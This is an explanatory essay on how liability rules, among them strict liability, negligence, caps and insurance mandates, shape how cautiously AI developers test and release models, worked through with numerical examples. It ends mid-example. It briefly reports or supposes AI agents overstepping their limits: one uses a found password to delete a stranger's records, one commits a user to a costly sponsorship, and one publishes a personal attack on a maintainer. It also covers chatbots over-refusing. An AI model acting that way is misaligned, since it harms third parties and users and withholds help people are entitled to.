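# How liability rules affect how cautiously AI systems are built and released

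## The main liability rules and what caution means for an AI system

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. When a careless driver hits a cyclist, or a faulty boiler floods a basement, a court can order the driver or the boiler's manufacturer to compensate the victim. In the United States and other common-law countries, most of this law is called tort law, and judges have developed much of it case by case. It applies to new technologies without any new statute. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls tort liability "ambient": it applies unless a law makes an exception, and no American law exempts software in general.

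A company that may have to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. An AI developer might test a system for longer before release, train it to refuse more requests, offer it to fewer people, or shelve it. It might also change nothing and treat the occasional payment as a cost of doing business. Its choice depends partly on the liability rule, which sets the conditions under which someone has to pay, and how much.

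### The rules, applied to one accident

Suppose a developer trains an AI model. A software firm builds the model into an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps without asking for approval at each one. An accountant subscribes to the agent and tells it to free up storage space. The agent finds a saved password for a server elsewhere in the building, logs in, and deletes three years of orders and invoices belonging to a florist who has never dealt with any of the three. Rebuilding the records costs the florist $60,000. For simplicity, assume the florist sues only the developer.

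Under **strict liability**, the responsible party pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The florist has to prove that the agent caused the loss, and the developer then owes $60,000 even if its testing was the best in the industry. Courts mostly reserve this rule for a short list of dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand. Weil thinks developing the most advanced AI belongs on that list.

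Under **negligence**, the responsible party pays only if it took less than reasonable care. American judges sometimes explain "reasonable" with a formula from a 1947 case, which Shavell (2002) sets out in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*: a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm the precaution could be expected to prevent. Suppose a step asking users to confirm any mass deletion would have cost the developer $100,000 to build and would have prevented ten accidents like the florist's. The developer was negligent to leave it out, and pays. If the only effective precaution would have cost $5 million, the developer was careful enough and the florist bears the whole $60,000 loss. The main difference between negligence and strict liability is who bears a loss that happens despite due care. The *Strict Liability* entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia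 of European Private Law explains that this loss stays with the victim under a fault rule, such as negligence, and moves to the responsible party under a strict one.

Negligence matters most in the United States for now. It is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, according to Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of how American tort law fits today's general-purpose models. American negligence law protects people fairly broadly against physical injury and property damage, but against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The florist's claim could therefore go ahead if a court treated the erased files as damaged property, but if it treated them as lost money, the florist might recover nothing, however careless the developer had been. Ramakrishnan calls gaps of this sort a "remedial black hole" and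 wants judges to close them. What follows assumes that the court treats the files as property.

**Product liability** is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. Lawyers distinguish three sorts of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit that departs from the intended design, such as a corrupted copy of the agent.
- A design defect affects every unit. Here, every copy of the agent can wipe a server without asking.
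- A warning defect is a failure to tell buyers about a danger, for instance that the agent will use any password it finds.

The agent worked as built, so the florist's best claim is that its design was defective. If the claim succeeds, the developer pays $60,000. One common test for design defects weighs the design's risks against its usefulness, which comes close to asking whether the maker was negligent, even though product liability is usually called strict. Another test asks whether the product fell short of what consumers expect, and Ramakrishnan describes this as arguably the only truly strict version. Whether software counts as a product is also unsettled in the United States. Even if it does, product liability covers commercial sale and distribution, so it would miss many harms from models that a company uses only internally, loses to thieves, or posts online for anyone to download.

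Legislatures can change the result under any of these rules. A **liability cap** limits the amount a liable party must pay. With a cap of $20,000, the developer pays that much and the florist bears the other $40,000. A **liability shield** frees a party from liability, either outright or if it meets stated conditions. An outright shield leaves the florist with the full loss. A conditional one might protect only developers that had published a safety plan, so the florist could recover money only if this developer had not published one. The best-known shield in American technology law, Section 230, protects website owners from liability for what their users post.

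An **insurance mandate** is a legal duty to hold insurance, or equivalent funds, against the harm one may cause. Other rules determine who is liable. If the developer is liable, its insurer pays the injured party, and the developer pays through its premiums. The mandate makes the most difference when a developer is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Without insurance, a start-up with only $5,000 could pay no more than that toward a $60,000 judgment. A statute can also combine an insurance mandate with other rules, for example by making developers strictly liable up to a cap and requiring insurance to match.

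### Developers, deployers, users and everyone else

In reality the florist could sue more than one party. The developer builds the AI model. The deployer uses it in a product or a business, as the software firm did here. The user gives the agent its instructions, and a third party is anyone else the agent affects. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it develops models and sells ChatGPT directly to the public.

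Each party in the florist's case could have prevented the accident. The accountant left a password unsecured, the software firm let the agent delete data, and the developer trained a model that treats finding a password as permission to use it. Courts have long had ways of dividing liability among several wrongdoers, but agents make this harder because the harmful step may be one that nobody chose. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts read the agent's logs and look for the point at which it departed from the task the user had authorised. An accountant who asks an agent to free up space has not authorised it to break into someone else's system, so this approach would shift responsibility from the accountant towards the companies. California's AB 316 bars those who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves simply on the ground that the system acted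 autonomously, but it does not specify how to divide liability among them.

The division matters for caution because a rule gives whoever has to pay a reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that takes a copy of a model, adapts it carelessly for diagnosing rare diseases, and harms a patient. Ramakrishnan suspects that no court would make the original developer pay unless the developer had some reason to expect the university to be careless. The developer would then feel pressure only indirectly, if universities started to demand safer models or better terms.

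It also matters whether an AI agent harms its user or someone else, as two incidents collected by Yao show. In March 2026, the *New York Times* reported on a man who had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In February, a volunteer software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution.

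The man bound for Davos was a customer, so he could cancel, switch to a rival, ask for a refund, or insist on a product that checks with him before it spends money. The software maintainer had bought nothing and had none of these options. Contracts add to this difference. According to Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, a company owes a duty of care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, but a contract can limit that duty in some cases. Customers who accept such a contract usually get something in exchange, if only a lower price, whereas the maintainer and the florist had agreed to no contract.

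Customers can sometimes make a company more careful without a lawsuit, but only if they can see the danger. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) illustrates this with restaurants. If diners know how likely each restaurant is to poison them, a dirty kitchen loses business, so owners clean up even when the law doesn't require it. But if diners know only the average risk across all restaurants, an owner who spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for it, and kitchens stay dirty. Buyers of AI agents are probably more like the second group, since few can test how often an agent will overspend or delete the wrong thing. Even perfectly informed customers would not protect strangers, because customers have little reason to care about risks to other people, just as a passenger choosing a taxi has little reason to care how many pedestrians the driver endangers.

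### What an outsider can observe

"Caution" is too vague to measure. A study has to look at particular things that companies do, and for AI there are roughly five.

The release date is the easiest sign of caution to record, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a company delayed a finished model for safety or because of a bug or a shortage of computing power. Testing before release is harder to see because companies choose what to publish, though lawsuits sometimes make claims about it public. Several allege that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 2024 to beat Google by a day, and cut months of planned safety testing to a week. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of being sued gives developers a reason not to investigate their models' dangers, or not to disclose what they find, because the results could become evidence against them. A safety report with little detail may therefore mean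 that the company did little testing or that it withheld results for fear of lawsuits.

Refusals and limits on use are easier to check, since anyone with access can send a model the same requests before and after a change in the law. Developers can also limit use without refusing requests. For example, when Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent questions on some sensitive topics to a less capable model.

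Developers can also limit who gets access to a model. A developer can offer it only through its own website and software connections, which lets it check identities and suspend accounts. It can let selected groups in first, as Anthropic did when it gave a powerful model to those responsible for critical infrastructure before the public. Or it can post the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Whether it posts the weights largely determines how well it can practice the fifth form of caution, which is monitoring a system after release and correcting or withdrawing it if something goes wrong. A developer that still runs the florist's agent on its own servers can add a confirmation step overnight. Once it has released the weights, it cannot recall them, and people with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards.

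Developers use their most powerful models inside their own companies, often before any release, and outsiders can't observe this use. A liability rule that makes developers slower to sell a model may have no effect on how they use it themselves.

### Care level and activity level

Economists distinguish a firm's care level, which is how much precaution it takes each time it does something risky, from its activity level, which is how much of the risky thing it does. In Shavell's standard example of driving, slowing down for curves is care and the number of miles driven is activity. For the florist's agent, adding a confirmation step before deletion raises the care level, while selling the agent to a thousand offices instead of a million lowers the activity level. The distinction matters because courts deciding negligence cases usually examine only the care level, whereas strict liability makes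 a firm pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, which gives it a reason to adjust both.

With AI, the question of how carefully a company acts can be hard to separate from the question of whether it should undertake the activity at all. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil treats releasing a model with unpredictable behaviour as a choice of activity, which negligence law doesn't cover, because nobody was careless if no known precaution would have helped. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless, and that juries are unlikely to be sympathetic to a company that says nobody could have predicted its product's dangers. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had used that defence when sued over its model's dangerous behaviour; the developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. This is some evidence for Ramakrishnan's view, although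 the first large group of such lawsuits is only a few years old and few have reached a verdict.

### Too much caution

More caution is not always better. In an example from Shavell, an accident would cause a loss of 100. With no care, the chance of an accident is 15%, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10%, for a total cost of 13. High care costs 6 and cuts the chance to 8%, for a total of 14. High care therefore leads to the fewest accidents but leaves society worse off than moderate care.

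The harm from an AI system's caution falls largely on people who go without its help. Ramakrishnan gives the example of someone asking a chatbot about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever a user uses the answer to self-harm, it has good reason to make the chatbot refuse such questions, even though many people ask because they want to take the right dose. Those people lose useful information, but they don't sue over an answer they never got. Firms may also leave whole markets. Selling chatbots to the public plausibly brings more legal exposure than selling equally profitable tools to businesses, so heavier liability could push a developer towards business customers without making either product safer. Researchers who counted only accidents would record both the refusals and the move to business customers as successes.

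### Other reasons for caution

Liability is also only one of the things that make a company careful, and the others, most obviously regulation, tend to change at the same time. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024, and almost 150 of them became law. Some of these laws have nothing to do with lawsuits. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

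The effect of reputation is harder to separate from the effect of liability, because lawsuits damage reputations. In a negligence claim, the victim's lawyers look for internal emails and skipped tests, and newspapers may report what they find. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that companies fear this publicity more than the damages. Customers also apply pressure, especially large businesses that can write their demands into a contract.

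Suppose the developer of the florist's agent adds a confirmation step a month after the florist sues. The lawsuit may be the cause, but so may a new state law, bad press, or a threat from the software firm to switch suppliers. Researchers who study other industries often separate such causes with a natural experiment, in which they compare firms affected by a change in the law with firms that weren't. That will be harder with AI, because a developer that sells the same model everywhere may change it everywhere when a single state changes its law, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

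## Theory: strict liability compared with negligence

Economists usually study liability with a simple model of an accident. A firm decides how much to spend on care, and that amount is x. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as the firm spends more. An accident causes a loss of L. The total expected cost to society is the spending on care plus the average harm that remains:

x + p(x)L

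The efficient level of care is the x that minimizes this sum. Beyond that point, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits the main result about care to the economist John Prather Brown, who showed in 1973 that strict liability and negligence can both lead a firm to choose the efficient level. Shavell (1980) added the activity level and found that only strict liability controls both.

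### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might cause one accident that does $1 billion in harm. The developer can do no extra testing, the standard testing that most of its industry does, or extended testing. The figures are invented.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra testing | $0 | 4% | $40m | $40m |
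| Standard | $10m | 2% | $20m | $30m |
| Extended | $25m | 0.2% | $2m | $27m |

Extended testing is the efficient choice. It costs $15 million more than standard testing and prevents another $18 million of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for its testing and for any harm, so its expected costs are the totals in the last column. It chooses extended testing because that total, $27 million, is the lowest. The court only needs to establish who caused the harm and how large it was, without deciding what good testing looks like.

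Under negligence, the result depends on what courts count as reasonable care. If they demand extended testing, a developer that does it spends $25 million and owes nothing, even if the accident happens. A developer that stops at standard testing is negligent, so it spends $10 million and expects to pay another $20 million in damages. A developer therefore chooses extended testing, as it would under strict liability, but victims bear the remaining $2 million of expected loss.

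But courts might accept industry custom, the precautions most firms in the industry take, as sufficient care. The developer can then do standard testing for $10 million and owe nothing. Extended testing would cost it another $15 million and save it nothing, because all the benefit would go to other people. The developer therefore stops at standard testing, and victims bear $20 million of expected loss.

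| What the developer expects to pay | Strict liability | Negligence, courts demand extended testing | Negligence, courts accept custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra testing | $40m | $40m | $40m |
| Standard | $30m | $30m | **$10m** |
| Extended | **$27m** | **$25m** | $25m |

American courts do not have to accept custom. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the 1947 formula for negligence, held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. Under that formula, our developer would be negligent because it skipped a $15 million precaution that would have prevented $18 million of expected harm. But a court needs the figures in the first table to reach that conclusion. Those figures are much harder to prove than what other companies do, since in a real case the two sides' experts would dispute every one of them.

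In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) expects that negligence would require AI developers only to follow well-established safety practices. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (CNAS, 2024, co-written by Ramakrishnan) described the industry's best practices as still emerging. If courts define reasonable care by those practices, AI companies will in effect set their own legal standard, and a company that tests less than its rivals would want to keep that standard low.

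### How many models to release

The example so far assumes that the developer releases the model. Suppose instead that the developer could release up to four models in a year, worth $60 million, $40 million, $26 million and $15 million to it before it pays for testing or harm. Each model needs its own testing and carries the risks in the first table.

With extended testing, each release costs society $27 million, so only the first two are worthwhile. A strictly liable developer bears that full cost and releases two. Under negligence, if courts demand extended testing, a court would find no fault with a developer that does it, so the developer pays only $25 million per release. It therefore releases the third model too, although that model is worth $26 million and costs society $27 million.

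That mistake is small because extended testing removes nearly all the risk. If courts accept industry custom as due care, releasing a model costs the developer only $10 million, so the developer releases all four. The expected harm is then $80 million, compared with $4 million under strict liability. Shavell argues more generally that the more harm remains after due care, the more excess activity negligence allows.

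For a firm that sells to the public, much of this effect comes through prices. In an example from Shavell, strictly liable taxi companies raise their fares to cover the expected cost of injuries to pedestrians, and people take fewer rides. Under negligence, careful companies leave that cost out of their fares, and people ride too much.

Courts could in theory find someone negligent for doing too much of an activity, but they rarely try, because they would have to decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. A court might well find one release careless, as Ramakrishnan argues, but it would struggle to decide how many models a company should release in a year.

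### Courts that make mistakes

These results depend on ideal conditions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists them: firms have no insurance, behave rationally and know the risks; markets have no other failures; and courts apply the law as intended.

In the example, courts that accept custom set the standard of care too low. Courts could also set it too high, but a developer will comply only if that costs less than falling short and paying for any harm. If courts demanded testing that cost $40 million, the developer would be better off doing extended testing and paying for any harm, for a total of $27 million, as if it were strictly liable.

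Unpredictable mistakes by courts can make a developer too cautious. Suppose standard testing satisfies the law, but there is a one-in-five chance that a court will wrongly find the developer fell short. The developer's expected liability is a fifth of $20 million, or $4 million. It would pay up to that amount for anything that removed the chance of a mistake, including paperwork that prevents no accidents.

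Uncertainty about the legal standard itself has a less predictable effect. A developer that does not know whether courts will accept customary testing or demand extended testing will do extended testing only if it thinks the chance that courts will demand it is above 75%. At 75%, standard and extended testing each cost the developer $25 million on average.

Strict liability avoids these mistakes because courts do not have to judge how careful the defendant was, and Weil considers it easier to apply to a highly technical industry for that reason. More victims have a valid claim under strict liability, but each claim is simpler and more likely to settle, and Shavell finds that neither rule clearly has lower total legal costs.

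### Precautions that courts cannot see

A court can consider only the precautions it knows about. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a company that blasts rock. A court can easily check whether the company put up a safety barrier. Judging how well the company trained its workers is harder, and the court may never learn of a new test that would have predicted the danger. If the company knows a court will overlook a precaution, negligence gives it no reason to take it, but strict liability does, because the company pays for the accident either way.

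Much of an AI developer's care, such as how seriously its managers took a worrying test result, is of this hidden kind. Safety research is an especially hard case, and Shavell observed in a 1980 article that firms will do too little of it if courts leave it out of the standard of care.

To see why, suppose nobody has yet invented extended testing and the developer could do so for $2 million. Under strict liability, the invention would cut the developer's expected cost from $30 million to $27 million on the first release alone, so inventing the test would be worth the money. Under negligence, no court would blame the developer for skipping a test that doesn't exist. Inventing it could hurt the developer, because courts might then require the test and raise the developer's costs from $10 million to $25 million.

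One of Weil's main arguments for strict liability is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so the law should reward companies for finding new precautions. Even under strict liability, developers would probably do too little of this research, since each bears the whole cost of a discovery that its rivals can copy. Trout gives this as one reason to expect AI companies to underinvest in safety.

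Ramakrishnan favors reforming negligence over replacing it. The proposed "malfunction doctrine" would let a victim take a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. The florist from the previous section might qualify, since a person who used someone else's password to delete business records would probably be committing a crime. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. The proposal therefore helps victims who lack evidence of carelessness, but it does not address the developer's activity level.

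### Harm that is hard to trace

Under both strict liability and negligence, victims have to show who harmed them, and some AI harms leave little evidence. Someone who loses their savings to a scam may never learn whether a model wrote the messages or, if so, which one.

If the developer in the example expects to pay for only 60% of the harm it causes, strict liability no longer leads it to choose extended testing. Standard testing costs it $22 million ($10 million for testing and $12 million in expected damages), while extended testing costs $26.2 million. Extended testing is cheaper only if the developer expects to pay for more than about 83% of the harm. Under negligence, if courts require extended testing, the threshold is 75%. It is lower because a developer that does extended testing avoids liability altogether, whereas a strictly liable developer still pays for the accidents that remain.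 A liability cap weakens the incentive in a similar way, as does having too few assets to pay damages.

One remedy is to increase damages in the cases that victims can prove. If a firm pays for only half of the accidents it causes, doubling the damages restores the right incentive on average. American law can do this through punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation for the harm. But Weil notes that courts reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, which victims of AI accidents could rarely prove.

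Uncertainty about the cause is another problem, because courts traditionally make a defendant pay only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a fraudster's messages are equally likely to have come from any of three companies' models. Each company's chance of being the cause is only one in three, so none pays, and liability gives none of them a reason to take care. If one company's chance is instead 60%, it pays in every such case, including the 40% in which it didn't cause the harm.

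Some courts have divided damages in proportion to each company's probability of having caused the harm. According to Shavell, this can restore the right incentives if courts know the probabilities. But when courts use market share instead, a company with an unusually safe product pays as much as a rival with a dangerous product and the same sales.

Weil expects AI harms to be traceable more often than, for instance, the harms of climate change. That seems reasonable for an agent that keeps logs on its developer's servers, but less so for a model that anyone can download and run privately.

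### Users and victims who can also take care

If a developer must pay for every file its AI system loses, a florist who uses the system has less reason to keep backups. Lawyers address this by pairing strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a careless victim. A milder version, comparative negligence, only reduces the payment. In the standard economic model, the defence leads both sides to take efficient care if the court can judge the victim's precautions.

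Strict liability with the defence doesn't solve the matching problem with activity levels. To choose the right amount of activity, the firm and the victim would each have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible. Shavell proved in 1980 that no liability rule based only on the harm and each side's care can get both activity levels right. Here, the rule leaves the victim's activity level unchecked. Someone who uses a power mower carefully, and knows that the manufacturer will pay for any injury, has no financial reason to mow less often. Similarly, a business that expects the developer to pay for its losses has little reason to run fewer AI agents overnight. Under negligence, it would bear those losses itself whenever the developer had been careful.

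So the choice of rule depends partly on whether the firm's behaviour or the potential victim's matters more. Shavell thinks the firm's usually does, for two reasons. Firms tend to have more precautions available, and more complicated ones, so courts miss more of them. And people who might be killed or seriously injured will protect themselves whatever compensation the law offers. Shavell accepts that the second reason does not apply when only property is at risk, as it was for the florist.

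For AI, this makes the case for strict liability stronger when the victim is a stranger than when the victim is a user. The florist could do little except keep backups, whereas a user decides which tasks to give an agent, which passwords it can access and how often it runs.

### Benefits that the developer does not capture

The main argument that strict liability makes firms too slow is that a developer pays for all of the harm its model causes but collects only part of the benefit. It can charge for access to the model, but not for everything that follows from it, such as a discovery that other laboratories build on.

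The third of the four releases was worth $26 million to the developer. If it also brought $10 million of benefits to other people, society would gain $36 million at a cost of $27 million, so the developer ought to release it. A strictly liable developer would not, because it would compare only its own $26 million with the $27 million cost. Under negligence, a developer that did extended testing would pay $25 million, less than the $26 million it would gain, and would go ahead. Ramakrishnan defends negligence for AI partly on the ground that it is more sensitive to such benefits.

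The usual reply is that governments should pay for the benefits separately. Shavell imagines a blasting job that causes $5,000 of harm and brings $1,000 of benefits to others, so the company should pay a net $4,000. It would pay $5,000 under strict liability alone and, if careful, nothing under negligence. Adding a $1,000 subsidy to strict liability produces the right amount. Weil makes the same argument about AI and calls freedom from liability a poorly targeted subsidy. The worked example supports this, because a developer under negligence escapes $2 million of expected liability per release if it does extended testing, and $20 million if courts let it stop at standard testing. The subsidy is therefore larger for the more dangerous model, whether or not anyone else benefits.

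The reply works only if the subsidy exists and is roughly the right size. To set the subsidy, a government would have to estimate benefits that the developer cannot measure well enough to charge for. Weil points out that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies, but grants that people can reasonably dispute whether they are well targeted. Shavell concedes that without a suitable subsidy, either rule could come closer to the ideal, depending on how large the harms and benefits are.

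Strict liability can also lead to too much caution when precautions take time. Suppose extended testing delays a release by three months, and people other than the developer lose $5 million of benefits by waiting. The total extra cost of extended testing is now $20 million, which is more than the $18 million of harm it prevents, so standard testing is better for society. A strictly liable developer would ignore other people's $5 million and do extended testing anyway. A negligence court could, in principle, take the delay into account. A flat subsidy for releasing models would not change the strictly liable developer's choice, because the developer would receive the subsidy however long it waited.

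Weil responds that developers can probably reduce risk a good deal without giving up much of the benefit, and that some delay is often desirable. Whether this is true depends on how much safety an extra month of testing adds and how much others lose in the meantime, which theory cannot settle. Studies that measure innovation before and after a change in liability are more useful here than lists of successful technologies. Hyperdimensional notes that COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile phone towers all had liability waivers, but they might have succeeded without them.

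### Abnormally dangerous activities

Lawyers call the activities that already carry strict liability, such as blasting, "abnormally dangerous". The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, sets two main conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Blasting meets both conditions, but driving fails the second because so many people do it.

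Weil's proposal to add frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, would have to meet both conditions. Weil can support the first by pointing out that no known method makes highly capable systems reliably safe. But the amount of risk that remains depends on what counts as reasonable care. In the worked example, the chance of an accident is 0.2% after extended testing and 2% after standard testing. Shavell argues for measuring the danger that remains after the care courts actually require. If courts accept customary testing as reasonable care, the remaining risk is ten times as high as with extended testing, which strengthens the case for strict liability.

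Opponents can answer that AI is too varied to treat like dynamite. The same model might draft a letter for one person and help another break into a hospital's computers. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits such general-purpose technology better because courts can adapt it to each situation. The condition also refers to physical harm, so it fits a model that helps someone attack a power station much better than one that books a conference place nobody wanted.

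The second condition depends largely on how a court describes the activity. Training frontier models seems uncommon, since only a handful of companies do it. But the Restatement also treats an activity as common if it is pervasive in a community, even when a single company carries it out, as with a network of gas pipes. A court that saw the activity as supplying AI to the public might likewise class offering a chatbot as common. Past decisions give little guidance. Courts have classed fireworks displays and the transport of hazardous substances as common, and they have disagreed about spraying pesticides.

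Shavell would abolish this second condition, which exempts dangerous activities when they are widespread and so cause the most accidents. It seems to exist only in the United States, and Shavell traces it to the advisers who drafted the first Restatement in 1938. One defence, associated with the judge and scholar Richard Posner, is that people value common activities too highly to cut back on them, so strict liability would achieve little. Shavell replies that people can do somewhat less of an activity without giving it up, and that strict liability would improve their hidden precautions even if they did not cut back.

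Shavell's 1980 article suggests that strict liability makes most sense when the dangerous activity is distinctive and its victims are going about their lives, because there is then little reason to want the victims to change their behaviour. Training a frontier model fits that description if the victim is a patient whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack, but less well if the victim is a business that chose to let an agent manage its accounts.

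Weil's earlier post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, suggests that courts could make the change themselves or state legislatures could instruct them to. Weil later favoured legislation. Developers respond to the liability they expect, and a court might not announce the rule until years after they had decided how much to test.

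## Theory: caps, limited assets, insurance and competition

In the worked example, an accident does $1 billion of harm and a strictly liable developer pays for all of it. A real developer might pay only $400 million, either because that is all it has or because a statute caps its liability at that amount even though it could pay more. In both cases, the developer will plan for a loss of $400 million, because the victims bear the rest.

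Economists have mostly studied judgment-proof firms, which lack the money to pay in full for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear power station. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a station it should not build, and spend too little on making it safe.

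### When the developer pays only part of the harm

Let A be the most that victims can collect from the developer after an accident. Under strict liability, the developer's expected cost is the cost of testing plus the chance of an accident multiplied by A:

- No extra testing: 4% of A
- Standard testing: $10 million + 2% of A
- Extended testing: $25 million + 0.2% of A

Standard testing costs $10 million and saves the developer 2% of A, so it is worth doing only if A is more than $500 million. Extended testing is worth doing only if A is more than about 83% of the harm, or $833 million, which is the same threshold as for harm that is hard to trace.

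Under negligence, if courts demand extended testing, the developer complies once A passes 75% of the harm, or $750 million.

| Most that victims can collect | Strict liability | Negligence, courts demand extended testing |
|---|---|---|
| Below $500m | No extra testing | No extra testing |
| $500m to $750m | Standard | Standard |
| $750m to $833m | Standard | **Extended** |
| Above $833m | Extended | Extended |

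So within a certain range, negligence leads to more testing than strict liability, because a careful developer owes nothing under negligence. Shavell proves the same result in a general model, where a firm needs fewer assets to reach the efficient level of care under negligence than under strict liability. The advantage depends on courts setting a high standard of care instead of accepting industry custom.

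Shavell's proof also assumes that care takes effort rather than money. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, the ranking can reverse when care costs money. A strictly liable firm that an accident would bankrupt in effect gets a discount on precautions, because after an accident the money it spent on them would have gone to victims anyway. A firm that takes due care under negligence owes victims nothing, so it bears the full cost of its precautions. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also find that negligence may do better than, worse than, or as well as strict liability. But the discount is small when accidents are unlikely. If the developer in the example pays for testing out of the same assets, none of the three thresholds moves by more than about $10 million, and negligence keeps its advantage.

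Paying for only part of the harm also raises the activity level. With a cap of $400 million per accident, the developer does no extra testing, and each release costs it an expected $16 million. Three of the four models it could release in a year are worth more to it than that, so it releases those three. The expected harm is $120 million, compared with $4 million under full strict liability.

A cap does not always have such a large effect. In the example, lowering the developer's maximum payment from $1 billion to $900 million would leave its testing unchanged, but lowering it to $800 million would end extended testing. Most real firms can adjust their precautions in smaller steps, so their care would fall more gradually. The effect depends on where the cap lies relative to the harm that the next precaution would prevent, which a legislature choosing a round number is unlikely to know.

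Unlike limited assets, a cap protects even companies that could easily pay, and it stays in place as they grow. Insurance can make up for a lack of assets, but it cannot undo a cap, because an insurer pays only what its customer owes.

The simple model leaves out future profits, which the owners of a bankrupt firm lose along with its current assets. Trout takes this point from the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. A developer with $300 million in assets and $600 million in expected future profits could lose $900 million, which is enough to make it choose extended testing. But the prospect of losing future profits makes a firm more careful only if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival. If the main threat is poor sales, Evans and Gilpatric find that the firm takes even less care than the simple model predicts. A start-up that will run out of money unless its next launch succeeds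 is probably in that position.

### Compulsory insurance

Firms with few assets have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Without insurance, the developer with $400 million does no extra testing and expects to pay $16 million. Full insurance would cost it at least $27 million, including testing, and most of the cover would be for harm it would otherwise leave unpaid. This is one reason to make insurance mandatory.

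Suppose the law requires the developer to insure against the full $1 billion, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. If the insurer can see how much testing the developer does, the premium is $40 million with no extra testing, $20 million with standard testing and $2 million with extended testing. If it can't, it has to charge every developer the same premium, which the last column below assumes is $20 million.

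| Testing | Cost of testing | Premium based on testing | Total | Total with a flat premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra testing | $0 | $40m | $40m | **$20m** |
| Standard | $10m | $20m | $30m | $30m |
| Extended | $25m | $2m | **$27m** | $45m |

If the premium depends on testing, even a developer with few assets will choose extended testing, as long as it can afford the $27 million. If the premium is flat, the developer will do no extra testing, because testing would cost it money and save it nothing. The insurer would then lose money and have to raise the premium to $40 million, but the developer would still have no reason to test. This is moral hazard, in which the developer takes less care because the insurer bears the loss.

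An insurance mandate with flat premiums can therefore reduce testing. A strictly liable developer with $900 million in assets would do extended testing without insurance but not with it. A developer with $400 million would not do it either way, but the mandate still has a benefit in its case. It raises the developer's cost per release from $16 million to $40 million, so the developer will release fewer models.

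Insurers often reduce moral hazard with a deductible, which is the first part of a loss that the customer must pay. In the example, a developer with a flat premium behaves as though the deductible were the whole loss, so it would do extended testing only if the deductible were more than $833 million. Few firms that needed the insurance could pay that.

How much insurance encourages caution therefore depends largely on what the insurer can observe. Shavell expects insurers to reward precautions that they can check cheaply, such as a safety device, but not those that are harder to check, such as good staff training at a power station. An AI insurer could probably confirm that a developer had run a particular test, but would find it harder to judge whether the developer's managers had taken a bad result seriously.

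A government could instead require firms to have a minimum amount of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares this policy with compulsory insurance. If insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement does more good than the best asset requirement. If they cannot, either policy may be better, because an asset requirement causes no moral hazard but shuts out small firms that ought to operate. Suppose a start-up with $50 million has a model worth $60 million. It could pay $27 million for extended testing and a premium based on that testing, and society would gain from the release. A rule that developers must have $833 million would keep the start-up out of the market.

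Shavell adds that neither requirement is usually desirable when a firm endangers only its own customers and they know the danger, since they will pay more for a safer product. Governments can also make someone else liable, such as a parent company for its subsidiary. The parent then gains nothing by moving a dangerous project into a subsidiary with no money.

### Racing a rival

Even a developer that can pay for all the harm may test too little if it has competitors. Extended testing takes longer, and some customers may buy from a rival in the meantime. Under full strict liability, extended testing costs the developer $27 million and standard testing costs $30 million, so the developer will choose standard testing if it would lose more than $3 million of sales by waiting. Extended testing is still the efficient choice, because the rival gains the sales the developer loses and society loses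 little.

The rival has the same problem. Suppose $8 million of sales go to whichever developer tests less:

- If both do extended testing, each has costs of $27 million.
- If only one does, its costs are $35 million, counting the lost sales, and its rival's are $22 million.
- If both do standard testing, each has costs of $30 million.

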